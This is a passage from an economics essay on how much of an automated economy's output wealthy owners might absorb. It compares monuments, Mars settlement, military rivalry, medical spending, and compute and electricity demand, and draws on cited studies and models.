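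A count of workers gives a rough check on Denning's average. James (2002) estimates in *How many built all the churches?* that modern builders would need about 340 men to match the pace of work at Chartres cathedral just after 1200. Chartres took about a tenth of the region's spending on churches, which suggests 3,400 builders in all. James multiplies this by five to include suppliers, adds their families, and triples the result to allow for churches that no longer stand. This gives close to 200,000 people, about 10% of the population. The factor of five comes from today's economy, and he calls the tripling a "wild stab". Even so, his 10% is for the busiest years, so Denning's average of more than twice that is hard to believe.

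Louis XIV's palace at Versailles cost less than its reputation suggests. The French school site Kartable puts the cost at 82 million livres from 1661 to 1715, or 3–4% of the kingdom's budget, and the publisher's summary of a book by Tiberghien gives 100 million over 53 years. Kampmann, in *The Sun King's Red Book of Household Accounts*, puts the crown's revenue in 1664 at 63.6 million livres. Spread evenly, the two totals would be 2.4% and 3% of that revenue each year. Spending was much higher in some years, and the accounts may leave out the pay of soldiers who dug canals for the fountains. But if the crown collected about a tenth of French output, the palace took only around 0.3% of output. Court life cost more than construction. In the late eighteenth century, the court at Versailles used up about 10% of the crown's tax revenue, according to Brewminate.

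The Apollo programme has the best records. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* uses the budget documents NASA sent to Congress to put its cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973. Older totals go as low as $19.4 billion, partly because people disagree about whether to count launch sites and staff. At its peak in the mid-1960s, Apollo cost about 0.4% of American output a year. NASA as a whole then took roughly 4.4% of the federal budget, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*.

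| Project | Approximate share | Who bore the cost | Who received the money or food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Pyramid | 1–3% of Egypt's workforce for about 20 years | Egyptian farmers, through the state | Masons, hauliers, cooks |
| Paris Basin churches | Perhaps 5–10% of the regional economy in the busiest years | Parishioners, merchants, clergy, nobles | Masons, quarrymen, carters |
| Versailles | 2–4% of crown revenue | Taxpayers and lenders | Builders, gardeners, artists |
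| Apollo | 0.4% of American output at the peak | Taxpayers | Engineers, factory workers, contractors |

### What stopped the builders

Medieval church building depended on ready cash, and when a parish ran out, it sent the masons away until it had collected more. In *Funding the early gothic churches of the Paris Basin* (1997), James estimates that about three-quarters of the money went to parish and monastic churches, and thinks local farmers and townspeople provided much of it. After 1200, church building in the north-east of the region fell by about 70%. James suspects that drought had ruined the vineyards that brought in the cash, and that royal taxes took some of what was left.

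At Reims, the new cathedral took four-fifths of all the money spent on churches in the district, and the townspeople revolted in the 1230s. James thinks the demands for money may explain how much they hated the project. Of these cases, Reims comes closest to a monument that took all that people could spare, but the four-fifths was a share of church spending, not of the whole surplus.

War limited Louis XIV's spending on Versailles. *Louis XIV* (Mansel, 2023) describes how the king had the palace's solid silver furniture melted down after 1689 to help pay his armies. Around 1690 he also abandoned a canal meant to bring a river to his fountains. But he kept extending the palace while France faced famine and defeat, so his subjects' suffering did little to limit him. On his deathbed he apologized for loving building too much. After his death, the court's entertainments stopped for seven years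 because his successor was a small child and the regent preferred Paris.

Apollo ended because it had achieved its purpose. President Kennedy had asked for a space programme in which America could beat the Soviets, and by 1973 NASA's budget request stated that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more funds. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* adds that spending at that level had "proved unsustainable". Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo's peak spending at roughly $42 billion a year in today's money, against about $6 billion for Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme. The American economy has grown about fivefold since the 1960s, so spending on Moon programmes has not kept pace with output.

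These limits would be weaker in an automated economy, so the small percentages are less reassuring than they seem. Machines could build a pyramid without taking farmers away from the harvest, and an owner with robot guards would have less to fear from a revolt. Elected governments ended Apollo and kept Artemis small, but a few private owners would not need voters' approval. Changing tastes would still interrupt projects, and so would owners' deaths, unless medicine prevented them.

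Automation would also end the builders' pay. World History Encyclopedia's *Great Pyramid of Giza* describes the pyramid's workers as skilled Egyptians who received payment, although many historians think some worked under a labour tax. Versailles supported weavers, furniture-makers and musicians, but many labourers and soldiers died bringing water to its gardens. In an automated economy, nobody would die doing this work or earn a living from it. Other people would benefit only afterwards, from what they could share, such as a view of the building or knowledge gained in building it.

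### A city on Mars

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, told a space congress in 2016 that he was accumulating assets mainly to pay for settling other planets. SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June 2026, and by midday Forbes estimated that Musk was worth $1.1 trillion (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What Elon Musk's trillion means in real terms*). Within two weeks, a fall in technology shares had taken him back below a trillion (Compton, 2026, *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune*), but by October he was above it again (Burleigh, 2026, *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*). Most of his wealth is in shares, and he could not sell them all at the current price.

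Musk guessed in 2019 that a self-sustaining city on Mars would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion. His fortune would cover the lowest estimate ten times over, but only a tenth of the highest. He has said that the city would need about a million tonnes of cargo, and in 2024 he put the cost of delivering a tonne to Mars at about $1 billion. At that price, delivering the cargo alone would cost a quadrillion dollars, more than eight years of world output. Delivery would have to become 10,000 times cheaper to bring this down to $100 billion, his lowest estimate for the whole city.

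If costs did fall that far, one city would not take much from anyone else. Even $10 trillion, spread over 25 years, is $400 billion a year, or about 0.3% of today's world output. In an economy 100 times larger, it would be 0.003%. A Mars programme could absorb a large part of output only if its owner kept wanting more cities and valued each as much as the first. Musk may think this way. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says Quadrillionaire Status 'Not Impossible' as SpaceX Wealth Soars* reports that in June 2026 he called becoming a quadrillionaire "not impossible" and pointed to industry in space. But his plans also change, and *Илон Маск — первый триллионер в мире* (2026), on the Russian site Hi-News.ru, reports that he has recently put the Moon ahead of Mars.

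Rulers with large plans often run out of resources before finishing them. Saudi Arabia announced The Line, a city 170 kilometres long for 9 million people. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that officials expected to finish only 2.4 kilometres by 2030. A year later, The Wall Street Journal reported that an internal audit had estimated the finished development would cost $8.8 trillion, seven or eight times the country's yearly output. The plan needed far more money than oil revenue could provide, and foreign investors did not make up the difference. An owner of self-multiplying machines would reach such a limit much later, if at all.

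Space settlement might leave non-owners better off than the same spending on Earth would. The first rockets would use metal, energy and factories that could serve other people, but a settlement that made its own machines from Martian rock would use nothing that people on Earth relied on. Non-owners would also benefit as settlers, if owners let them go.

A harder problem is that a wish that doesn't weaken as it is fulfilled can make an owner less generous. An owner who already has all the palaces he could enjoy loses almost nothing by giving away 1% of his income, but one who values each new space settlement as much as the last gives up 1% of everything he hopes to achieve. He may see feeding people on Earth as a poor use of the money.

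### Military spending

A country that wants to be safe from a rival has to look at what the rival spends. The economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests shows where this leads. Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth *V* to each, and one that spends *x* while its rival spends *z* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *z*). The best reply to a rival's spending is:

*x* = √(*V* × *z*) − *z*

If each country's output is 100 and the prize is worth 20, a country whose rival spends 1 does best by spending about 3.5. The rival's best reply is then about 4.9, and the two soon settle at 5 each, a quarter of the prize. If both had stopped at 1, each would have had the same even chance of winning and 4 more to spend on other things.

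In the model, if output and the prize both rise 100-fold, each country's military spending rises from 5 to 500, which is still 5% of its output. The share rises only when the prize grows faster than output. If the prize were worth as much as each country's entire output, each would spend 25% of its output.

American figures fit this fairly well. Defence took about 37% of output in 1944, during the Second World War, and under 4% in 1948. It rose to about 14% during the Korean War, was about 9% at the height of the Vietnam War, and fell to 3% by the end of the 1990s. It rose again during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but was back at about 3% in 2024. Since 1953 the economy has grown roughly eightfold, while defence spending, measured the same way, has less than doubled. Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, spent about a third of its output on defence in 2024.

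So the share of output spent on defence has followed the level of danger rather than the country's wealth. Nuclear weapons, which can deter a much larger force at moderate cost, may have contributed to the American decline, as may voters' demand for pensions and health care. The collapse of the Soviet Union, which most Western analysts estimated was spending 10–20% of its output on defence in the 1980s, also contributed. Rivalry can start again. In 2025 the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of output by 2035.

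Unlike a palace, defence benefits non-owners as well as owners if it prevents an invasion. It has also paid wages to soldiers and arms workers. Automated forces would still provide the protection but would end most of those wages.

Advanced AI could greatly raise the stakes of military rivalry. If a country that fell a year behind could lose its independence, both sides might put most of their output into weapons, or into machines that build more machines, and would see every transfer to non-owners as a risk. An owner who wanted to be generous could simply stop building a palace, but it would be harder to stop building weapons because the rival might continue. Treaties have sometimes helped, as in 1922, when the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, which were easy to count. Agreements would be harder to check if a factory could switch from delivery drones to armed ones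 within a week.

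## Medicine at the frontier

Owners who did not want to outspend rivals or build monuments would still want to stay alive. People can have enough food or furniture, as the models of satiation assume, but few feel they have had enough healthy years. Medicine could therefore take a growing share of owners' income even if they lost interest in everything else.

### Why the best share for health rises with income

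People can spend money on enjoying this year more or on living longer. Hall and Jones point out in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that extra spending on this year's enjoyment soon adds little, as when someone with two cars buys a third. Another year of life doesn't lose value in this way, and it is worth more to someone who can spend it in comfort. So as people get richer, they do best to spend a larger share of their money on health.

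In the simplest version of the model, lifetime wellbeing is the number of years a person lives times the wellbeing of each year. If *s* is the share of income spent on health, the best choice satisfies:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *a* / *e*

A 1% rise in health spending lengthens life by *a*%, and a 1% rise in all other consumption raises a year's wellbeing by *e*%. If *e* falls faster than *a* as people get richer, the share of spending that goes to health rises.

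In Hall and Jones's main case, a year's wellbeing equals *b* − 1/*c*, where *c* is other consumption and *b* reflects the value of being alive at all. So *e* equals 1/(*b* × *c* − 1), which shrinks quickly as *c* grows. The table shows an invented example with *b* = 3 and *a* fixed at 0.1.

| Income | Other consumption | *e* | Best share for health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 33% |
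| 32.5 | 10 | 0.034 | 74% |
| 2,575 | 100 | 0.003 | 97% |

(Income and other consumption are multiples of their starting levels.)

Health spending takes up nearly all income in the last row, yet people still consume 100 times as much of everything else. In this example, other consumption eventually grows with the square root of income, so health spending never absorbs all the growth.

The example also assumes that money can always buy more life. By the last row, people live 2.6 times as long as at the start, or about 209 years if lifespans began at 80. If births stayed constant, the population would eventually be 2.6 times as large, and a fixed share of output would be split among more people. Hall and Jones note that if nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, health spending would stop rising once people reached that limit. Its share of a growing income would then fall.

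Their estimates for the United States suggest that extra health spending already improves health little at the oldest ages. They measure health status as the inverse of the death rate. A 1% rise in spending improves it by only 0.04% for the oldest group, compared with 0.25% to 0.4% for young children and the middle-aged. Even so, the best share of output to spend on health exceeds 30% by 2050 in most of their runs, with a range from 23% to 45%. Life expectancy rises only from about 77 years in 2000 to about 81.5.

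These results depend heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value. In the main case, 1% more consumption makes another dollar worth about 2% less. If the figure is only about 1%, the best share to spend on health gradually falls. Hall and Jones cite studies that support the main case. In these studies, the value people place on their lives, judged by what they will pay to avoid risks, rises roughly twice as fast as income. But Hall and Jones calculate what would be best for society, which may differ from what people choose.

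### What American spending has done since

Americans spent 5.2% of total resources on health in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. The rise then slowed. Cutler and Klarnet (2026), in *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?*, compare actual spending with a forecast that government actuaries made in 2010, when health spending was 17.2% of GDP. Extended to 2024, the forecast implied that health spending would reach 21.2% of GDP. It was actually 18.0%, almost $1 trillion less in that year alone.

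Growth in health spending's share of GDP has picked up again. CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* reports official projections of 18.7% for 2026 and 20.6% for 2034. If the share kept rising at that pace, it would reach about 24% in 2050, near the bottom of Hall and Jones's range.

Economists have three main explanations for why health spending outgrows income, apart from how insurance works. People may want more health care as they get richer, inventors may keep developing new kinds of care, and the Baumol effect may raise the price of care. The evidence on income is mixed. Richer countries spend a larger share of their income on health than poorer ones, but within the United States, people with higher incomes spend only slightly more than others. Hall and Jones suspect that insurance hides the effect of income, since insurers pay most of the bill and decide much of what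 care patients can get.

Prices explain little of the recent growth in health spending. CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* attributes the strong growth in 2023 and 2024 mainly to patients using more care and different kinds of care. In 2025 health prices rose 2.6%, about the same as prices in general, while health spending rose 4.5% after inflation. Prices mattered more between 2000 and 2010, when the prices that private insurers paid hospitals rose 2.3 percentage points a year faster than general inflation. After 2010 the gap shrank to 0.5 points.

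Medical technology can raise or lower spending. Cutler and Klarnet describe a cycle in which the first treatment for a disease is expensive and has bad side effects, so researchers look for something better. Later treatments partly replace earlier ones, so they add less to spending, and the last may be a cheap cure, as with the polio vaccine. Many first treatments appeared between the 1960s and the 1990s, when costs rose sharply. Since then, drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol have prevented many heart attacks and strokes that would have needed hospital care.

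By their estimate, money-saving technology accounts for 21% of the gap between forecast and actual spending, and slower price growth for 24%. Between a tenth and a quarter comes from weaker demand, partly because insurers restricted treatment and made patients pay more. That portion is less reassuring, since some patients probably went without care they needed. But the technology estimate is evidence against the idea that medical progress must cost more.

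### Treatments that cost millions

Gene therapies, which add or repair genes in a patient's cells, are mostly still at the expensive start of this cycle. *Price Analysis of Gene Therapies* gives launch prices for 26 of the 27 that American regulators had authorized by January 2026. Adjusted for inflation, these prices range from about $250,000 to $4.4 million, with a median of $1.23 million. The most expensive is Lenmeldy, a one-time treatment for a fatal inherited disease in which infants can lose the ability to walk and talk.

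These prices have had little effect on total spending, because most of the diseases are very rare. *Managing the challenges of paying for gene therapy* cites a forecast that 85 new gene therapies would win approval by 2032 and cost $35–40 billion over ten years at list prices. That is less than 0.1% of American health spending over the same period.

Sickle cell disease is a harder case because it is much more common. It affects about 100,000 Americans, and two gene therapies for it have list prices of roughly $2 million and $3 million, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Sickle Cell Gene Therapy May Be Unaffordable for Some State Medicaid Programs*. Treating every patient at those prices would cost $200–300 billion, or about 4–6% of one year's American health spending. Half of these patients depend on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Thirty-three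 states have joined a scheme that ties what Medicaid pays for such therapies to how well they work (Boggs, 2025, *CMS' gene therapy access model goes live, with 33 states on board*).

Nearly 8 million people worldwide have sickle cell disease, most of them in Africa. Treating them all at $2 million each would cost about $16 trillion, or 13% of a year's world output. If output grew a hundredfold and the price stayed the same, the bill would be 0.13% of output. Whether the price would stay the same depends on what patients are paying for.

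### Discovery, another dose and personal care

Discovering a treatment costs the same however many people use it. The total cost of making doses rises with the number of patients, but better machines and competition among manufacturers can lower it. Some patients also need people to look after them, and an hour that a nurse spends with one patient cannot be spent with another.

Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to discover and $50 a dose to make, and each patient needs one dose. Another treatment needs no discovery, but each patient needs 500 hours of a carer's time a year, at $40 an hour.

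| Patients | Drug: cost per patient, including discovery | Care: cost per patient each year | Care: total cost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,050 | $20,000 | $20 million |
| 1 million | $1,050 | $20,000 | $20 billion |
| 100 million | $60 | $20,000 | $2 trillion |

If a thousand owners had already paid $1 million each for the discovery, giving all 8 billion people a dose at $50 each would cost $400 billion, or about 0.3% of today's world output. If output grew a hundredfold, the same $400 billion would be 0.003% of it. The care treatment cannot spread this way because a full-time carer can look after only four patients, so 100 million patients would need 25 million carers.

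Real treatments combine these costs. To treat sickle cell disease with gene therapy, doctors remove some of the patient's cells, have a laboratory alter them, and return them after chemotherapy. Every patient therefore needs a separate batch and weeks in hospital. Xtalks' *The Most Expensive Drugs on the Market in 2026* describes different difficulties with Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with a muscle-wasting disease. Its delivery tool is hard to produce in large amounts, only two sites can make it, and hospitals must use each dose within 14 days of arrival. Automated factories might solve most of these problems.

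Treatments for one person's unique mutation are harder to make affordable, because no other patient can share the cost of discovery. The American Academy of Actuaries' *What Actuaries Need to Know About Emerging Therapies* describes a February 2026 proposal by American regulators to approve a general method of gene editing instead of each treatment made with it. Patients with different mutations could then share most of the development cost, and AI that designed the individual edits would reduce the rest.

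Even hands-on treatment can become cheaper if patients need less of it. In the early 2000s, a typical American hip or knee replacement required five days in hospital, and 30% of patients then moved to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. Surgeons have since learned to operate through smaller cuts, and by 2024 more than three-quarters of hip and knee replacement patients were not admitted to hospital. For major surgery in general, an operation without admission costs about 40% less than one with admission.

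Full automation could lower the cost of care much further, since factories could copy a machine that nurses patients. Care might stay expensive only where patients want it from a human.

### How long poorer people wait

A treatment that is cheap to make can still be expensive if only one firm may sell it. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the date of application, and during that time the owner can charge whatever buyers will pay.

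Extreme inequality makes this worse. In the earlier example, someone with 100 times the consumption would pay about 15,000 times as much for another year of life. So if a non-owner would pay up to $500 for a drug, an owner might pay $7.5 million. Suppose 1,000 owners and a million non-owners need it. A firm that has to set one price would earn $7.5 billion by selling only to the owners, but about $500 million by selling to everyone for $500. It would choose the high price, and a million people would go without a drug that costs $50 to make. The firm could earn even more by charging the two groups different prices, as drug companies often do between countries, but only if it could stop people from reselling the cheap doses.

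HIV treatment shows how far drug prices can fall and how much harm a delay can do. When effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, a year's supply cost $10,000 or more. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic copy for about $350, which it could do partly because India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves. By 2023 the price for poor countries was below $45, and by the end of 2024 about 31 million people were receiving treatment, roughly three-quarters of everyone with HIV. But AIDS killed more than 10 million people in the decade after the drugs arrived. Even at the low price, many patients depended on foreign donors, and American aid cuts in 2025 disrupted treatment for some of them.

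A course of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir had an American list price of $84,000 in 2013, but Egypt soon obtained local versions for less than $100 and treated about 4 million people. In the United States, patents expired on several bestselling drugs, including the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and the resulting savings in 2011 and 2012 equaled 14% of the country's drug spending in 2010.

Differences in lifespan are a broader test, though many things besides medicine affect them. Angus Deaton writes in *The Great Escape* (2013) that British aristocrats lived no longer than ordinary people until about 1750, but by 1850 they lived nearly 20 years longer, as new knowledge about health helped those who could use it first.

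Rich Americans still live much longer than poor Americans. *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States* (Chetty et al., 2016) matched tax records to deaths and found that the richest 1% of men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%, and the richest women 10.1 years longer than the poorest. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by 2.3 years for men in the top 5% by income and 2.9 years for women. In the bottom 5%, men gained 0.3 years and women almost nothing. The poorest Americans gained very little from 13 years of growth and medical progress, though they did not lose years as the rich gained them.

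Expensive treatments probably explain only a small part of the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor. Chetty and co-authors found that poor people's life expectancy varied from place to place with smoking and other habits, but not significantly with access to medical care. Illness also makes people poor, which widens the gap. In Norway, where everyone has public health care, Kinge and co-authors (2019) found a gap of 13.8 years for men and 8.4 for women between the richest and poorest 1%. So giving non-owners the same medicines as owners would not by itself make them live as long.

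A crisis can quickly widen the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor. In California, the gap between the richest and poorest neighbourhoods grew from about 11.5 years in 2019 to 15.5 in 2021, during the pandemic.

### Cheaper screening and costly extra years

AI has already reduced the human work in breast cancer screening, a common kind of care. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to screening with AI. The AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

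Mammography screening with AI found 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare. Doctors also diagnosed fewer cancers in the two years between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, although a difference that small could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

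Cutting two readings per woman by 44% leaves about 1.1. As long as a radiologist must read every image, the cut can't exceed 50%, so further large savings would require letting the AI read some images alone. The trial does not support doing that, since a radiologist examined every image. It also used one AI system in one country, and the researchers have yet to study whether the method saves money overall. Still, it is good evidence that AI can improve ordinary care while using less of radiologists' scarce time.

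Research into slowing ageing, by contrast, creates a new expense instead of reducing an old one. Altos Labs, which tries to rejuvenate cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion from investors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put $180 million into a similar company, Retro Biosciences. The trade site Longevity.Technology counted about $8.5 billion of investment in the whole field in 2024. That is a lot for treatments that may not work, but it equals only 0.16% of American health spending.

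Most of this money pays for discovery, so non-owners could benefit greatly if the research succeeds. Once its patent ended, a pill that slowed ageing would be like the $50 drug. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, by contrast, has said he pays about $2 million a year for doctors, tests and treatments to keep his own body young. Other people can learn from the results he publishes, but they cannot share his doctors' time.

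If longer life required that kind of individual work, owners' demand for it might have no limit. (Living on as software would need computing power instead.) Suppose one extra year costs an owner $1 million and each further year costs twice as much as the one before. A fortune of $1 trillion would then buy nearly 20 extra years, and a fortune 100 times larger would buy fewer than 27. Owners who wanted those last years badly enough would spend almost everything on them, and machines that could have served other people would be used to keep a few owners alive.

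Yet even these owners could share while giving up little. The owner with $1 trillion would pay about $524 billion for the twentieth year, so giving away 1% of the fortune, or $10 billion, would shorten the owner's life by about a week.

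## Computing power for personal use

If people could ever live on as software, an owner who did would pay for compute instead of doctors. Compute has many other personal uses, and the same chips can switch between them within seconds, so an owner who has had enough of one use can move on to another. Compute could therefore absorb a large part of output if even one personal use stays worthwhile no matter how much compute it gets.

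### What one person could do with it

The simplest use of extra computing power is to have an AI system work longer on each request, either by reasoning at greater length or by answering many times and keeping the best answer. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown and colleagues, and the ARC Prize foundation reported measurements of this in 2024.

| Test and AI model | Basic score | Score with more compute | Increase in compute |
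|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, OpenAI's o1 | 74% | 93% | 1,000 attempts instead of one |
| Visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 | 76% | 88% | 172-fold |
| Repairing software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 16% | 56% | 250 attempts instead of one |

In mathematics, halving the number of wrong answers took about 40 times as much compute, and on the puzzles about 170 times as much. Repeated attempts helped more with software bugs because automatic tests could show which repairs worked. Brown and colleagues found that without such tests, methods of choosing the best answer stopped improving after about 100 attempts. Newer models solve nearly all of these mathematics problems on the first attempt, so people who waited a year or two got cheaply what would have been very expensive earlier.

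Energy use follows the same pattern. According to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. But the energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If that continued, a request that now takes 1,000 times as much energy as a simple one would, within three years, take no more than the simple one takes today.

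An owner could also run many agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) found that a coordinated team did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which the agents could divide up. Teams did 39 to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depended on the one before. An owner's attention is also limited. Someone who spent every waking hour supervising a million agents could give each of them about 21 seconds a year, so the agents would have to manage one another. The owner would also need a goal large enough to keep them busy.

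Research might be such a goal, for example on a disease in the owner's family, but its returns also fall as researchers use up the easier discoveries. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where AI can do all production and research. In the long run, the level of technology grows in proportion to research compute raised to the power 1/*β*, where *β* measures how quickly discoveries become harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates *β* at about 3 for the American economy. At that value, 1,000 times as much research compute makes technology only 10 times better. A society that valued future output as much as present output would do best to use 1/(1 + *β*), or a quarter, of its compute for research. Other people could also use the owner's discoveries, unless the owner kept them secret.

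A simulated world for one visitor needs only a limited amount of compute, because a person's senses take in only so much detail. That limit no longer applies if the owner wants its inhabitants to have thoughts and feelings of their own. They would then be digital persons, and nobody knows whether software can be conscious. Running them could take a lot of hardware. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, using a 2023 count, and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, all the world's computers combined could have matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains.

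For an owner living as software, each extra year might cost the same as the last, whereas in the earlier medical example each year cost twice as much as the one before. Suppose such a life needs 1 kilowatt and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity would then cost about $880 a year, and $1 trillion would pay for more than a billion years, leaving aside the chips. The owner would use only 1 kilowatt at any moment, so even an extremely long life would take very little from other people in any one year. Living 1,000 times faster would presumably take about a megawatt (1,000 kilowatts), and a million copies of the owner would take a gigawatt. An owner who valued every copy's life equally would keep wanting more copies just as strongly, like someone who wants ever more space settlements.

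### How much electricity a million agents need

A million agents that each draw 1 kilowatt need 1 gigawatt in total. An average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the same power would supply roughly 800,000 homes.

One owner could do this without much effect on the world, but a few thousand could not. The world used 28,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. That is an average of about 3,200 gigawatts, so 3,200 owners with a million agents each would use as much electricity as the whole world. There are roughly that many billionaires today, but they could not afford it yet. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50–60 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 3,200 gigawatts would cost $160 trillion, more than a year's world output.

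If efficiency improved tenfold each year for three years, a million of the same agents would draw only a megawatt, about as much as 800 homes. An owner who wanted a fixed amount of help would soon use a trivial share of the world's electricity, while one who wanted as many digital persons as possible would run a billion instead of a million on the same power.

Data centres are still a small part of the economy. According to the IEA, they used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.7% of the world's total. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that they will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The projection assumes governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). On this projection, data centres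 would use about 3% of all electricity in 2030 and account for roughly a tenth of the growth in electricity use from 2025 to 2030.

The Chinese outlet Jiemian News gives the investment figures from the same *Outlook*. Investors spent $565 billion on data centres in 2025, nearly 0.5% of world output. They will spend about $4 trillion more by 2030, about three-quarters of it on centres that specialize in AI. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at its peak, though some may never be built.

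Companies building data centres are already competing for parts. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last through at least the end of 2027, and orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. In some places, data centres also wait years for a grid connection. Factories can make more memory and turbines, so these shortages threaten non-owners less than a lasting shortage of land or energy sites would. In the meantime, makers of phones and ordinary computers may have to pay more for memory, and their customers may have to pay more for the devices.

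### Household power bills near data centres

Households compete with data centres most directly for electricity. One of the clearest cases is PJM, an American grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand peaks, and customers pay for this through their bills. For the year from June 2025, the auction price rose more than ninefold. The grid's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost, or 63%, to existing and expected data centres.

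The research institute IEEFA reported in 2025 that average household bills would rise as a result by about $18 a month in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio. If data centres caused 63% of the increase there too, they added $10 to $11 a month. By early 2026 the market monitor had attributed about $23 billion to data centres, almost half the cost of three successive auctions. That figure includes forecast demand from centres that did not exist yet, so part of what households paid was for expected rather than actual demand.

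Growing demand for electricity does not always raise bills. In 2025, Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall in American states where electricity use grew quickly between 2019 and 2024. This was probably because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. According to the IEA, new demand can lower prices where there is spare supply, but it raises them where supply is tight. Data centres are especially likely to raise prices because companies can build them faster than others can build power stations and lines.

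Governments and regulators can also charge data centres for the grid upgrades they require, which can protect households from most of the cost of new lines. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough that its data centres would not raise household bills. But if the supply of power could not grow, households would still have to outbid data centres for it or rely on the government to reserve some for them.

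### Businesses, ordinary users and the rich

Luxury consumption by the rich accounts for little of the demand behind these bills. Data centres serve companies that write software, store records, stream films and sell AI services to other companies. The building boom is mostly investment, made in the hope that businesses and ordinary users will pay for the results.

Personal use of AI is already common, but most of it takes little computing power. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) counted about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, who sent about 18 billion messages a week. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. OpenAI's Sam Altman says an average query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. At that rate, all these messages would use about 0.3 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.1% of what data centres use. This estimate excludes training models, and heavy reasoning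 or video would need much more electricity.

Everyone could therefore have basic access using very little electricity. The IEA estimates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. Divided among 8 billion people, that is less than half a kilowatt-hour each, worth about 5 cents.

People who pay more get more use and longer reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI offered a free version of ChatGPT with limits, a plan for $20 a month, and one for $200 a month with much higher limits and a model that used more compute on hard questions. Google's most expensive plan cost $250 a month. These gaps matter to someone who can't afford $20, but even the top prices are tiny for an owner. If the richest 1% of American households all bought a $200 plan, they would spend about $3 billion a year, less than 1% of what investors spent on data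 centres in 2025. Owners could spend far more by paying for each task instead of subscribing. There is little sign so far that they want to do so for their own enjoyment, although cheap, more capable agents may change that.

### Wages and the price of compute

Even people who never use AI would feel the price of compute through their wages if they still had jobs. In Restrepo's model, an employer can hire a person or buy enough compute to do the same work. If that takes *c* units of compute, and each unit adds *A* to output, then in the long run:

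wage = *A* × *c*

Workers keep some value because each of them frees *c* units of compute for other uses. If the economy has *q* units of compute per worker, the labour share of income is *c*/(*q* + *c*). Suppose each unit of compute earns *A* = $1 an hour and *c* is 30, so the wage is $30 an hour. When *q* is 30, workers receive half of all income. When *q* reaches 2,970, they still earn $30 an hour, but that is only 1% of income.

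Restrepo distinguishes essential work, such as producing food and energy, from work the economy can grow without, such as crafts and hospitality. Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of essential work. Some of the other work may still be done only by people, but only because so many are available that using compute for it would be wasteful. Their pay is then below the cost of replacing them with machines. This is less encouraging than Imas's view that customers will pay more for work done by a person. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch.

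The model suggests that AI would leave workers as a group with wages that buy at least as much as before. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving 1% of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they added to the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange work so that no such move can raise it. Workers in the AI economy must therefore earn at least their old wages in total, though some may earn less.

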